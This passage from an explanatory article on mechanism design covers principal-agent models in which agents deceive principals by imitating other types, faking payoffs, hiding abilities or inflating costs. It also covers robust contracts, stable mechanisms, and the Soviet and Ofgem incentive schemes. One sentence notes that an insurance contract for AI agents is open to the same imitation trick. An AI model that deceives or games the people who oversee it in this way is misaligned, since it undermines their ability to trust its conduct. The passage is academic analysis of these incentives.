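|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 patrolled ¾ of the time, poacher attacks area 1 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| Even patrol, poacher attacks area 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even patrol, poacher attacks area 2 | −⅓ | 0 | −0.005 |

The naive ranger in effect offers the first two rows, and both types choose the second. The better policy offers the first and third rows, and each type does best by choosing the row meant for it. This policy is therefore a menu of two contracts that satisfies the incentive constraints. Under it, the ranger earns ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.005 = 0.2475. The ranger gives up 0.005 against type B to make type B's contract unattractive to type A, just as the buyer cut the high-cost supplier's order to make it unattractive to the low-cost supplier.

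The most the ranger can earn from a single patrol against both types is 0. If it patrols area 1 more than half the time, it gains from type A but loses slightly more to type B, which moves to area 2.

Unlike the supplier's menu, this one includes the agent's own conduct. The ranger cannot order anyone to attack area 2, but the policy works because the ranger judges the poacher's type by its attacks, so a poacher who wants type B's patrol has to keep attacking as type B would. If type A could get the even patrol and then go back to attacking area 1, it would earn 1 again.

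The ranger could not earn more than 0 against such a poacher with any pair of patrols. To gain from type A, it would have to patrol area 1 more than half the time. Type B's patrol would have to guard area 1 at least as heavily, or type A would choose that patrol instead. Type B would then attack area 2, and the ranger would lose more to type B than it had gained from type A. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* leaves this kind of poacher to future work. The insurance contract for AI agents described earlier is vulnerable to the same trick.

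### When insisting on honesty costs the principal

In the proof of the revelation principle, the principal gives an honest agent whatever it would have got by lying. This may be impossible when the outcome includes the agent's own response, because an agent that is honest about its type must also be seen to respond as that type.

Suppose an employer has keen workers, who always work hard, and lazy ones. In a good office, a lazy worker gets 5 from working hard and 6 from slacking. In the basement, those payoffs are −1 and 0. The employer earns 10 from anyone who works hard and nothing from anyone who slacks. It gives the good offices to workers who behave like keen ones and sends the rest to the basement.

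Lazy workers then pose as keen ones, because they prefer working hard in an office to slacking in the basement, so the employer earns 10 from everyone. An honest version of this policy would have to give offices to people who behave like lazy workers and rely on them to work hard, but a lazy worker in an office slacks. If half the workers are lazy, the employer can earn no more than 5 on average from any policy under which everyone is honest.

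This problem goes away if the agent may act on its true type after reporting a type. The employer would then lose control over lazy workers, who would claim to be keen, take the office and slack off. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies this setting and proves that the principal can do as well with truthful mechanisms as with any others.

Pretending can also help both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent that moves second and acts on its true preferences will always defect, so the principal defects too and each gets −2. But if the agent consistently behaves as though it prefers mutual cooperation, the principal can safely cooperate, and each gets −1.

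### What it costs to ignore deception

A principal that ignores deception can lose nearly all of its payoff. One example in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* has two equally common types and a principal that chooses between strategies 1 and 2. Type A always gives response a, and type B always gives response b. The principal earns 1 if it plays strategy 1 and the agent gives response b, 0.01 if it plays strategy 2 and the agent gives response a, and nothing otherwise. Both types prefer strategy 2.

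A trusting principal plays action 2 against type A, to collect the 0.01, and action 1 against type B. Type B then poses as type A, so the principal earns 0.01 from both types. If the principal played action 1 against both, type B would gain nothing by posing, and the principal would earn 0.5 on average, which is 50 times as much. With 0.001 in place of 0.01, it would be 500 times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as this payoff approaches zero.

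If agents were honest, the principal could quickly compute its best policy by treating each type separately. When N types may imitate one another, no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/N of the best policy's value unless P = NP. This holds whether or not the principal requires honest reports, even if the agent has only three responses. The proofs use the same network problem as Castiglioni and colleagues' proof that good menus are hard to compute when effort is hidden. The principal can easily secure 1/N of the best value by designing its policy for whichever type offers it the most. If the number of types is small and fixed, it can also find the best policy quickly.

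As with hidden effort, the principal can do better by using a lottery, here to choose the patrol and the attack that go with each reported type. In one example with three equally common types of poacher, the first attacks whichever area has fewer patrols. Each of the other two has a favourite area and will pose as the first type if that lets it attack there. If the policy fixes which area the first type attacks, one of the others will pose as it, and the ranger's payoff is at most 1/3. If a coin toss decides the area, neither gains by posing, and the ranger's payoff rises to 2/3. If the principal also requires honest reports, it can find the best policy of this kind quickly by linear programming. Without that requirement, the problem is as hard as before.

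The paper also reports simulations with randomly generated games, where deception did much less harm. A principal that trusted a deceitful agent usually earned almost as much as it would have from an honest one, because many of the lies happened to help the principal. The best policies did much better than a single strategy for all types, and without the honesty requirement the principal usually earned more from them than it would have from honest agents. The loss from trusting the agent grew with the number of types and was clearly larger when some types' interests were more opposed to the principal's than others'. Random games are a poor model of poaching, where the poacher's interests are directly opposed to the ranger's, so the averages offer little reassurance in such cases.

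Both the theory and the simulations assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants. When the paper instead required every agent to prefer its intended choice by a margin of 0.01, on payoffs between −1 and 1, the principal lost only 2 or 3% of its earnings. With a margin of 0.1, it typically lost about a third.

### An agent that can claim any payoffs

The poacher could imitate only one other type, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the agent can behave as if it had any payoffs. The principal cannot detect the deception, because every response fits the payoffs the agent is pretending to have.

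The principal's safety level is the most it can guarantee itself if the agent always responds in the way that is worst for the principal. The agent can lead the principal to any combination of a strategy and a response that gives the principal at least this level. It does this by appearing to prefer responses that harm the principal whenever the principal tries something better for itself. The agent cannot push the principal below the safety level, because the principal would then do better with the strategy that guarantees that level.

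This makes the best lie easy to compute. For each of its possible responses, the agent solves one linear program to find the principal's strategy that maximises the agent's true payoff while leaving the principal its safety level. The agent then picks the best result and constructs false payoffs that lead the principal there, which also takes polynomial time. For almost all payoffs the principal might have, the agent can make the target the principal's only best choice by accepting slightly less, so the agent doesn't depend on how the principal breaks ties.

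In the poacher example, the ranger's safety level is about −0.0025, and the best lie earns type A about 1.005, barely more than the 1 it gets by imitating type B. In other games, the agent can gain much more by lying. Suppose an agent has a safe response that always earns it 0.1, and another that earns it 1 if the principal plays strategy 2 and nothing if the principal plays strategy 1. The principal earns 1 if it plays strategy 1 and the agent doesn't play safe, and nothing otherwise. Against an honest agent, the principal plays strategy 1 90% of the time, which is just low enough to keep the agent from playing safe, and the agent gets 0.1. If the agent behaves as though playing safe were worth 0.99, the principal plays strategy 1 only 1% of the time, and the agent gets 0.99.

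### Hiding what the agent can do

Besides hiding its preferences, an agent can hide its abilities. A software developer might conceal a fast way of doing a job while the client is working out what to pay. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, studied an agent that chooses which actions the principal believes it has. The principal offers the contract that would be most profitable if the agent had no other actions, and the agent then does what the principal expects. As in the earlier model of hidden effort, the principal cannot fine the agent. The principal sees how often each outcome occurs, so the agent's results must match those expected from the action it is supposed to be taking.

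If the principal cannot check costs, the agent takes the whole surplus. Suppose the agent can complete a project worth 100 at a cost of 30, and can also do nothing at no cost. It behaves as though it had only these two options and the project cost it 100. The proof has three steps:

1. The principal believes that the agent will do nothing unless the expected payment for doing the project is at least 100. A payment of exactly 100 is enough, because the principal can pay only for a result that never occurs when the agent does nothing.
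2. The principal therefore expects to earn 0 whether it pays for the project or not. By the usual convention, it chooses what the agent prefers. (If the agent pretended that the cost was 99, the principal would strictly prefer to pay.) The agent does the project for 30 and keeps 70.
3. The agent cannot get more than this, because the principal can always earn at least 0 by paying nothing, and no action produces a surplus of more than 70.

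The result depends on the principal having no idea what the work should cost. Unlike the buyer in the supplier example, the principal has no list of possible costs it could use to detect a false claim.

If the principal can check costs, the agent must actually incur any cost it claims, but it can still raise its costs by wasting effort. A 2023 paper on technology design by Daniel Garrett and three co-authors covers a simpler case, in which the agent can commit to any technology, including a free one, and the principal responds to that choice.

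Suppose that success is worth 1, that achieving it with probability y costs the agent c(y), and that the principal pays the agent a share of the proceeds. The agent raises y until the extra cost c′(y) equals its share, so a principal that wants a success rate of y must give up a share of c′(y), and it keeps (1 − c′(y))y. The agent chooses its costs so that the principal keeps the same amount R whatever success rate it aims for, which means that

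c′(y) = 1 − R/y, for y between R and 1.

The principal is then willing to choose y = 1 and give the agent a share of 1 − R. Adding up the extra costs from R to 1 gives a total cost of 1 − R + R ln R, so the agent keeps −R ln R. This is largest at R = 1/e, about 0.37, where the agent and the principal each get 1/e and the remaining 0.26 covers costs. If the agent had chosen a technology that cost nothing, the principal would have paid it nothing.

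Deng and Li add the requirement that the agent cannot claim costs below its true ones. Suppose the project worth 100 again has a cost of 30, and the agent can also try for a lower chance of success at a proportionally lower cost. A principal that knew this would offer a 30% share, earn 70 and leave the agent with no profit. By inflating its costs, the agent gets a share worth 74.25 and incurs costs of 48.50, of which 18.50 is wasted. The agent and the principal each end up with 25.75, which is 70/e.

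With only two outcomes, or with contracts that pay a fixed share of the proceeds, the agent does worst when its costs rise in proportion to success. The agent can secure at least 1/e of the largest possible surplus even if there are many outcomes and the principal can use any contract.

The principal's guarantee is weaker and applies to the two-outcome and fixed-share cases. If the most productive of the agent's basic actions is worth L times as much to the principal as the least productive one, leaving aside doing nothing, the principal gets at least

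(1/e − 1/e²)/(1 + ln L)

of the largest possible surplus. This is 23% when L is 1, 7% when L is 10 and 4% when L is 100. Without a limit on L, the principal's share can be arbitrarily small. The principal never earns more than it would if it knew all the agent's actions, and the agent never earns less. The total can rise or fall. In the example, it falls from 70 to 51.50.

### Committing to a menu before learning

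A principal that knows the possible types and their probabilities doesn't have to infer an agent's type from its behaviour. If the buyer in the supplier example infers types from refused trial orders, it ends up ordering 5 units for 25 from every supplier and earns 12.5, but with its best menu it earns 17. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* proves that there is always a policy that keeps every type honest and earns the principal at least as much as its best single strategy.

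This remedy depends on having a list of types. If the agent can imitate any payoffs, the principal would need a policy that covers all of them, and Birmpas and colleagues expect the best such policy to be very hard to compute. Deng and Li's principal wouldn't look for a policy at all, because it doesn't know that the agent is hiding anything.

### Learning slowly on purpose

Wu and colleagues studied a principal that has to learn the agent's preferences while interacting with it. In each round, the agent draws a new type and reports a type, which may be false. The principal sees only the reports and its own earnings, while the agent knows the principal's algorithm. The agent might therefore misreport now to distort what the principal learns and get better terms later.

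Their remedy is for the principal to wait before using what it learns. If it ignores each observation for ℓ rounds, a lie cannot affect the agent's terms until after that. Suppose the agent's payoff in any round is between −B and B, and the agent values each round at γ times the one before. The most that a lie told today can gain it later is

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ).

If B is 1 and γ is 0.9, a delay of 100 rounds limits the gain to about 0.0005, so the agent will lie only when honesty would gain it almost nothing in the current round. During the delay, the principal can repeat its last mechanism or use one that ignores the reports.

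The principal's loss is measured against using the best mechanism from the start with an agent that cares only about the current round. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, it is about ten times as large and the loss per round is about a tenth as large.

The method relies on the agent discounting the future. With γ at 0.99, keeping the gain within the same limit requires a delay of nearly 1,300 rounds, and if the agent does not discount the future, no delay is long enough.

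### The cost of keeping up an act

Imitation can also hurt the agent while the principal is still learning. Type A lost 0.8 in the ranger's trial season, and would have lost more if the ranger had needed more than one attack to be convinced. If agents' choices are partly random, the principal needs many observations, and the imitator has to act against its own interests for longer.

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, modelled a regulator that pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling instead of driving. It pays more to people whose past choices suggest they need more persuading, so a keen cyclist could drive more than they want to in order to get a larger payment. The paper cites a 2014 study of people who did something similar, working less to get a subsidy meant for the under-employed.

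To find out when the act pays, let C be the least it can cost the cyclist per round in true preferences, and let R be the difference between what the largest and smallest payments are worth to a cyclist who keeps up the act. Let D measure how differently the real and pretended types choose (it is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between their choices at any payment). By round t, the regulator has seen t − 1 choices, and the cyclist's gain in that round is at most R√((t − 1)D/2). Imitation therefore cannot pay in any round with

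t < 1 + (2/D)(C/R)².

For example, if one type cycles 57% of the time and the other 50%, D is about 0.01. If the act also costs at least half of R, the agent cannot profit from it in any of the first 50 rounds. This protection lasts longer when the two types are more alike, so a regulator that is slow to tell people apart personalises its payments less well but is also harder to fool.

The paper tests this in simulations based on real travel choices in London, with one type that leans towards cycling, one towards public transport and one towards driving. The regulator paid these types nothing, £0.10 and £0.90 respectively. When the regulator believed the travellers' claims at once, cyclists gained by posing as another type. When it had to infer their type from their choices, cyclists did better by being honest, because posing as another type lost them more than it gained.

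Araldo and colleagues criticise earlier models, including those of the poacher and of the agent that can claim any payoffs, for making manipulation too easy. The criticism is only partly fair, because in both of those models the agent has to keep responding as the type it is imitating, which can lower its payoff. But the models do leave out what the agent must give up to convince the principal in the first place.

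The London result assumes that a manipulator picks one false type and sticks to it, so it doesn't cover a traveller who pretends only on days when pretending is little trouble. The formula also protects the regulator only in the early rounds, so someone who expects to make the same journey for years might accept a loss at first to collect larger payments later.

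## What happens when the principal's model of the agent is slightly wrong?

The buyer's best menu in the supplier example, 8 units for 22 or 2 units for 10, relies on unit costs of exactly 2 and 5. Suppose the cheap supplier's unit cost is really 2.1. It then earns 22 − 16.8 = 5.2 from the large order and 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 from the small one, so it takes the small one. The buyer now earns 8 from either supplier, so its average profit falls from 17 to 8.

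Very little of this comes from the higher cost itself, because a buyer that knew the cost was 2.1 would adjust the menu and still earn 16.71. The size of the error hardly matters. A supplier with a cost of 2 + δ earns 6 − 8δ from the large order and 6 − 2δ from the small one, so it takes the small order for any δ above zero, and a cost of 2.001 reduces the buyer's profit as much as a cost of 2.1. An error is harmless if the supplier's cost is lower than the buyer thinks, since a supplier with a cost of 1.9 strictly prefers the large order. An error about the expensive supplier also hurts the buyer only if the true cost is higher. At 5.1, that supplier would lose 0.2 on the small order, so it refuses, and the buyer's average profit is 13.

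Mistakes about the prior do much less harm. If the buyer thinks half its suppliers are cheap when only a quarter are, each supplier still picks its own contract, and the buyer earns 12.5 where the best menu would earn 14. If the true share is 45%, the buyer loses less than 0.1. (With several agents, not knowing the prior causes further trouble; see "Does the principle hold with several agents or several principals?")

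### Why a better model may not help

*Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010) studies a seller that knowingly uses a simplified model of its customers. For example, preferences might depend on where a customer lives, while the seller's data treat everyone in a county as living in one spot. The seller can refine the model by using cities instead of counties, and then postcodes, but its loss may not disappear as the areas shrink.

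The best menu leaves some type indifferent between each item and an alternative, so a small error in the principal's model can lead that type to choose the wrong item. The damage depends on what it chooses instead. In the menu for costs spread evenly from 2 to 5, a supplier with a cost of 3.01 instead of 3 sells 5.98 units instead of 6, which hardly affects the buyer. In the two-type menu, a small error can move the low-cost supplier from an order that earns the buyer 26 to one that earns it 8.

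When types can be ranked on a single scale, refining the model brings neighbouring contracts closer together, so a small error that tips the agent from one to the next does less and less damage. But when types differ in several ways, agents are often indifferent between very different contracts, as with the supplier of two goods whose costs are positively correlated.

Madarász and Prat's proof uses an example in which no refinement helps. Suppose, for illustration, that customers are spread evenly over positions from 0 to 2 and production costs nothing. Everyone would pay 100 for a generic product. A customer at a position t above 1 would pay 100 + 40(t − 1) for a version made for that position, and 80 less for each unit of distance between t and the version's position. The best menu offers the generic product at 100 and, for every position above 1, a version priced at what the customer there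 would pay for it. This menu earns 110 per customer on average.

Suppose the seller's model includes only positions at every quarter. The seller offers a version for position 1.5 at 120 and one for 1.75 at 130. To a customer at 1.6, they are worth 116 and 112, so the customer buys the generic product. If the seller instead offers a version for every hundredth, a customer at 1.505 values the one for 1.50 at 119.8, but it still costs 120. However fine the model, everyone whose position isn't exactly on the seller's list buys the generic product, and the seller earns 100 from each. In the published version of the paper, *Sellers with misspecified models* (2017), Madarász and Prat call such losses "large and non-vanishing".

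### Sharing the profit on each item

One remedy is for the principal to work out the best menu as if its model were right, and then give the agent a fixed fraction τ of the profit on each item. An item with price p that costs c to make is then sold for p − τ(p − c). If the principal is a buyer, it shares the profit by raising each payment.

In the supplier example, the buyer earns 26 on the large order and 8 on the small one. With τ at 4%, it pays 23.04 for 8 units and 10.32 for 2 units. A supplier with a cost of 2.1 now earns 6.24 from the large order and 6.12 from the small one, so it again makes the right choice. The expensive supplier makes 0.32 on the small order and would still accept it if its cost were 5.1. The buyer's average profit is 16.32.

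The large order earns the buyer 18 more than the small one, so sharing 4% of those earnings with the supplier makes the large order more attractive to the supplier by 0.72. An error of δ in the cheap supplier's cost makes it less attractive by 6δ, so a 4% share is enough for errors of up to 0.12. Smaller errors require smaller shares, and the buyer's loss now shrinks along with the error.

Madarász and Prat prove a similar guarantee for a large class of problems. Let ε be the greatest distance between a true type and the model type that stands for it, and let K measure how quickly values change with the type. No value in the model is then off by more than Kε, as a fraction of the largest possible profit. The argument runs as follows:

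1. Suppose the model type would choose item A from the original menu, but the true type chooses item B from the discounted menu.
2. The model type likes A at least as well as B at the old prices, and the true type likes B at least as well as A at the new ones. Their values for each item differ by at most Kε, so the discount on B can be smaller than the discount on A by at most 2Kε.
3. Each discount is τ times the item's profit, so B's original profit is at most 2Kε/τ below A's.
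4. The discount itself costs the principal at most τ. The total loss is at most τ + 2Kε/τ, which is smallest when τ = √(2Kε).

That limits the loss to 2√(2Kε). The proof uses the argument twice. The first use shows that the best menu in the model earns nearly as much there as the best menu in reality earns in reality. The second shows that the discounted menu earns nearly as much in reality as the original did in the model. The full bound is therefore 4√(2Kε), which goes to zero as the model improves.

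Making the model a hundred times more accurate makes the bound only ten times smaller. To guarantee a loss of at most 4%, the seller has to know customers' values to within 0.005% of the largest possible profit. In the supplier example, an error of 0.1 per unit on 8 units is 2.5% of the largest possible surplus of 32. The formula then recommends sharing 22% of the profit, which would leave the buyer with 13.2. The guarantee is useless here because the permitted loss exceeds the buyer's entire profit. The formula has to cover every problem in the class, so a buyer that knows which ties matter can share much less.

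The discount must be larger for more profitable items, as it is when the principal shares the same fraction of the profit on each. Madarász and Prat considered every rule that starts from the model's best menu and adjusts the prices using only the price, the cost, K and ε. Such a rule fails in some problems, however accurate the model is, if there is a range of prices and costs, starting from zero, in which a more profitable item does not get a strictly larger discount. In the example of the personalised products, cutting every price by 5 does not change what customers choose, because the generic product becomes cheaper by the same amount. Cutting every price by 5% works, because the customer at 1.505 then gains 5.8 from the version made for 1.50, which costs 114, but only 5 from the generic product. With a version for every hundredth, the seller earns about 104 per customer instead of 100.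 The result does not show whether some other form of profit sharing, or a method that does not start from the model's best menu, would do better.

Principals may also simplify on purpose, because finding the exact menu takes too much computing or surveying each customer costs money. Such a principal can use profit sharing to price a menu built from a short list of typical customers. A principal with fewer resources ends up with a rougher list, fewer items and deeper discounts.

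The guarantee applies to a single agent, or to many agents who do not affect one another, and only when the principal's cost does not depend on who buys. This excludes insurance, where careless customers cost more to cover. The principal also needs to know an upper limit on the error in its model.

### Contracts that need less knowledge

A principal could also drop the detailed model. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied hidden effort when the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and assigns no probabilities to the rest. The principal judges a contract by its worst result across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

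A principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions can guarantee itself a minimum average profit by paying the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose it pays one-third, and one of the known actions would earn the agent 400 on average. Any unknown action the agent prefers must also earn it at least 400. The principal keeps twice what it pays, so it gets at least 800 on average.

Carroll proved that no other contract guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share of output. Under any contract, the principal knows for certain only the least that the agent will settle for. On a graph of payment against output, the contract is a curve, and a point marks the worst average result for the principal that is consistent with that minimum. The principal can replace the curve with a straight line that touches it from above and passes through that point. The line pays at least as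 much at every output, so the agent's minimum does not fall, and the principal never does worse than at that point. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can remove it without affecting the agent's choice.

If the known action produces y on average and costs the agent c, the best share of output to pay the agent is √(c/y), which guarantees the principal an average of at least (√y − √c)². For a project that produces 100 at a cost of 25, the principal pays the agent half the output and is guaranteed at least 25. If the agent takes the known action, the principal gets 50.

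A principal that knew the agent could only do the project or do nothing might instead pay for a result that never occurs without work. An average payment of 25 would be enough, and the principal would keep 75. But that contract guarantees the principal nothing, because it leaves the agent with no profit. If the agent had an action the principal didn't know about, which cost nothing and occasionally produced the rewarded result, the agent would prefer it even if it almost always produced nothing.

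Carroll proved that letting the agent choose from a menu, with a different contract for each set of actions the agent might have, guarantees the principal no more than the best single contract. According to *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, drawing the agent's share at random can raise the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, but adding a menu still does not help.

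Carroll's result holds only if the agent cannot pay fines. If it could, the principal could sell it the project for 75 and be sure of the whole known surplus. The result also requires the agent's private gain from harmful actions to be limited, so it offers little protection against an agent that might steal all the output.

### Guarantees for any cost or any demand

*Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) applies the same approach to a buyer that knows what each quantity is worth to it but nothing about the supplier's cost. The paper measures a payment rule by the share of the largest possible surplus that the buyer is sure to keep, whatever the supplier's cost.

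Suppose q units are worth 2√q to the buyer, who offers to pay half of that, √q. A supplier with unit cost c delivers 1/(4c²) units, which leaves the buyer with 1/(2c). The largest possible surplus is 1/c, so the buyer keeps half of it whatever the supplier's cost. The supplier gets a quarter, and the last quarter is lost because the supplier delivers too little.

No other payment rule guarantees the buyer more than half. For example, if the share fell as the order grew, the supplier would gain less from each extra unit and stop earlier, and the buyer would keep less than half for some supplier costs. When the buyer's value is q^σ/σ for some σ between 0 and 1, the best share is σ, and the guarantee is always above 1/e, or 37%. The guarantee is weaker if unit costs may rise with quantity, because the first units might then cost the supplier almost nothing. In the example, the best share drops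 to 41% of the buyer's value, and the guarantee also drops to 41%. When unit costs may rise, the guarantee falls to zero as σ approaches 1.

These figures don't carry over to the supplier example. A buyer that valued q units at 10q − q²/2 and paid 60% of that would pay at most 6 for the first unit. It would therefore get nothing from suppliers with costs between 6 and 10, even though trade with them would be worthwhile. Bergemann and colleagues give a general condition on the buyer's values and the supplier's costs that ensures a positive guarantee, but this example doesn't meet it.

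Bergemann and colleagues point out that rules maximising the buyer's lowest possible profit depend heavily on the list of possible costs. Suppose the buyer is sure that the cost is at most 5 and offers to pay its full value for any quantity, minus 12.5. Every supplier with a cost of at most 5 then delivers the efficient amount, and the buyer earns 12.5. But a supplier with a cost of 5.1 would refuse, because trade with it creates a surplus of only 12.005.

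The table compares the buyer's average profit from these offers when the costs are 2 and 5, as the buyer believes, and when one cost is 0.1 higher.

| What the buyer offers | Costs 2 and 5 | Costs 2.1 and 5 | Costs 2 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units for 22, or 2 units for 10 | 17 | 8 | 13 |
| The same menu with 4% of the profit shared | 16.32 | 16.32 | 16.32 |
| Its full value minus 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
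| 60% of its value | 11.94 | 11.83 | 11.66 |
| The best menu for the true costs | 17 | 16.71 | 16.81 |

Small errors in the buyer's model hardly affect a contract that pays 60% of the value, but that contract gives up about 5 even when the model is right. Profit sharing does much better here because the buyer's model is nearly correct. A buyer with no idea of the costs would have no menu to adjust.

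For sellers, the corresponding rule is a constant mark-up. *Cost Based Nonlinear Pricing* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2023) considers a seller that offers goods of different quality and knows its costs but not how much its customers value quality. If quality q costs q²/2 to make, the seller should charge twice the cost. A customer who values each unit of quality at v then buys quality v/2, and the seller earns a quarter of the largest possible surplus from each customer. No other menu guarantees a larger share across all distributions of values.

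Under this constant mark-up rule, customers get half the surplus. Whatever the distribution of their values, they gain at least as much on average as they would from a seller that knew the distribution and offered the most profitable menu for it. The seller may earn much less than it would from that menu. If customers' values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, it earns exactly half as much.

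### When the data support the wrong offer

A buyer's own records may not reveal its mistake. The buyer whose cheap suppliers really have a cost of 2.1 sees every supplier choose the small order. If it still believes that costs are either 2 or 5, it will conclude that all its suppliers are expensive and switch to the best offer for a known cost of 5, which is 5 units for 25. Every supplier accepts, as the buyer expects, and it goes on earning 12.5 when it could earn 16.71. Nobody has lied to it, although an agent could also bring about this outcome deliberately (see "What can an agent gain when the principal infers its type from behaviour?").

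Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study a related trap. The principal knows which types are possible and what each would do, but not the prior over types. After running a mechanism for a long time, it knows how often agents send each message and can rule out any prior that would have produced different frequencies. Feng and Liu call a mechanism stable if it is the best under at least one remaining prior.

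The ordinary revelation principle is not enough for this problem. A shop that posts a price of 30 learns only what share of its customers value the product at 30 or more. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the shop asks customers for their values and sells at 30 to those who report at least 30. Sales and payments are the same, but the shop now learns the whole distribution of values and may discover that another price would earn more. Because every truthful direct mechanism reveals the prior, studying only direct mechanisms would miss those that the principal keeps using because they reveal so little.

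Feng and Liu therefore pair each direct mechanism with a filter. Agents report their types truthfully and the rule applies to those reports, but the principal sees only a filtered version of them. For the posted price, the filter shows only whether each report is at least 30. In general, the filter must reveal at least as much as the outcomes do. Feng and Liu call the pair a fictitious direct mechanism because nobody would run it. Their fictitious revelation principle applies to any mechanism and any equilibrium in which each agent's strategy is a best reply whatever the others' types. For each such equilibrium, some truthful pair produces the same outcomes and gives the principal the same information about the prior.

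The converse holds if the filter is deterministic, meaning that each such truthful pair corresponds to a real mechanism. It can fail if the filter is random, because an agent in a real mechanism can pick whichever single message suits it best, while an agent that misreports its type to the pair gets the whole random mixture of messages for the type it reports.

Stability alone rules out very little. Suppose customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. At a price of 30, the shop sells to 70% of them and earns 21 per customer, although a price of 50 would earn 25. But the shop's records would look the same if 70% of customers valued the product at exactly 30 and the rest valued it at nothing. If the shop believes this, it will think 30 is the best price. It could justify any other price in the same way.

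Feng and Liu therefore require a mechanism to remain stable if the principal learns "a grain of truth", the true distribution for any sufficiently small group of types. If the shop learned how many customers have values between 30 and 31, it would see that a price of 31 sells to 69% of customers and earns 21.39, so the price of 30 fails the test.

For a seller with one product, a posted price provably passes exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue, meaning that no small change in price raises revenue. If revenue has a single peak, as it does when values are evenly spread, only the best mechanisms pass. The seller may then settle on the best price without learning the prior.

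If revenue has two peaks, the seller can get stuck on the lower one. Suppose two-thirds of customers have values spread evenly from 20 to 40, and the rest from 80 to 100. (The theorem also needs a few customers at every other value, but they barely change the figures.) At a price of 25, the seller sells to five customers in six and earns 20.83 per customer. Prices of 24 and 26 both earn 20.80, so small experiments make 25 look best. A price of 80 would earn 26.67, but the seller can't tell from its records which buyers would have paid 80 and which would have paid only 25.

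Feng and Liu also criticise worst-case design, because a mechanism chosen for its worst case may produce data that rule that case out. For example, under the constant mark-up, each customer buys a quality equal to half their value, so the seller's sales records reveal the whole distribution of values. The mark-up is the most profitable menu for a particular Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. If the records instead showed evenly spread values, the seller could double its profit by switching to the best menu for that distribution.

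## Have menus made firms and people report truthfully in practice?

Soviet factories used to earn a bonus for beating their targets, so a manager gained by convincing the planners that the factory could produce very little. In 1971 the Soviet Union began to replace this system with one in which the factory chose its own target and the bonus depended on both the target and the result. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman showed why an honest target was the manager's best choice within a single planning period.

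The planners first gave the factory a tentative target y₀, a tentative bonus B₀ and three coefficients, α, β and γ. The factory then chose its own target, z. If it went on to produce y, its bonus was

- B₀ + β(z − y₀) + α(y − z) if it met or beat its own target
- B₀ + β(z − y₀) − γ(z − y) if it fell short

The scheme works if α < β < γ. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

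Suppose the tentative target is 100, the tentative bonus is 50, and the coefficients are 0.7, 1 and 1.3. A factory that knows it can produce 110 earns 60 by choosing a target of 110. If it chooses 100, it earns only 0.7 for each of the ten units above target, so its bonus is 57. If it chooses 120, its planned bonus is 70, but it loses 13 for falling ten units short, so it also gets 57.

If a factory is unsure of its output, setting a slightly higher target gains it β − α per unit if it beats the target and loses it γ − β per unit if it falls short. Its expected bonus is therefore highest when its chance of meeting the target is (γ − β)/(γ − α). In the example this chance is one half, so the factory announces its median forecast. A manager who dislikes risk will announce a lower target.

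Honesty is the best choice only once the tentative target y₀ is fixed. An honest factory's bonus is B₀ + β(y − y₀), so the factory in the example would gain 10 if it could persuade the planners to set y₀ at 90 instead of 100. Misstating its own target by ten units would cost it only 3. One way to persuade them is to produce less (the ratchet effect). Weitzman thought the new scheme reduced this problem, since the planners were supposed to fix the numbers for a whole five-year plan. But the rules also let them reassign targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted past bonus schemes to even out payments between factories.

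Weitzman had only sporadic reports of how the scheme worked, and he reserved judgement. Some enterprises had trouble understanding it, and planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply the formula after unforeseen events. Grigoriadis states in lecture slides that the scheme did not work in practice, but a line on a slide is weak evidence.

Weitzman also suggested using the formula for government contractors, with costs in place of output, so that a firm would reveal its best cost estimate at the start. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, later ran a scheme that worked much the same way.

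### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Private companies own Britain's gas and electricity networks, and each is largely a monopoly in its region. The regulator, Ofgem, limits their revenue for several years at a time, based on what it thinks they need to spend. For the price controls known as RIIO-1, which began in 2013 (2015 for local electricity networks), each company forecast its total spending, and Ofgem compared the forecast with its own estimate, the baseline.

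The Information Quality Incentive used each company's forecast to set an upfront payment and the company's share of any later saving or overrun. Companies with lower forecasts got larger shares, as in Laffont and Tirole's menu of cost-sharing contracts. The table shows part of the matrix for the transmission companies, from Ofgem's workshop slides *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), where "totex" means total expenditure. The baseline is 100, and the last six rows give the company's total reward or penalty.

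| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 | Forecast 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Payment at the outset | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Spends 90 | 7.50 | 7.13 | 6.50 | 5.63 | 4.50 |
| Spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 0.50 |
| Spends 110 | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 | −3.50 |
| Spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 | −7.50 |
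| Spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 | −11.50 |
| Spends 140 | −17.50 | −16.63 | −16.00 | −15.63 | −15.50 |

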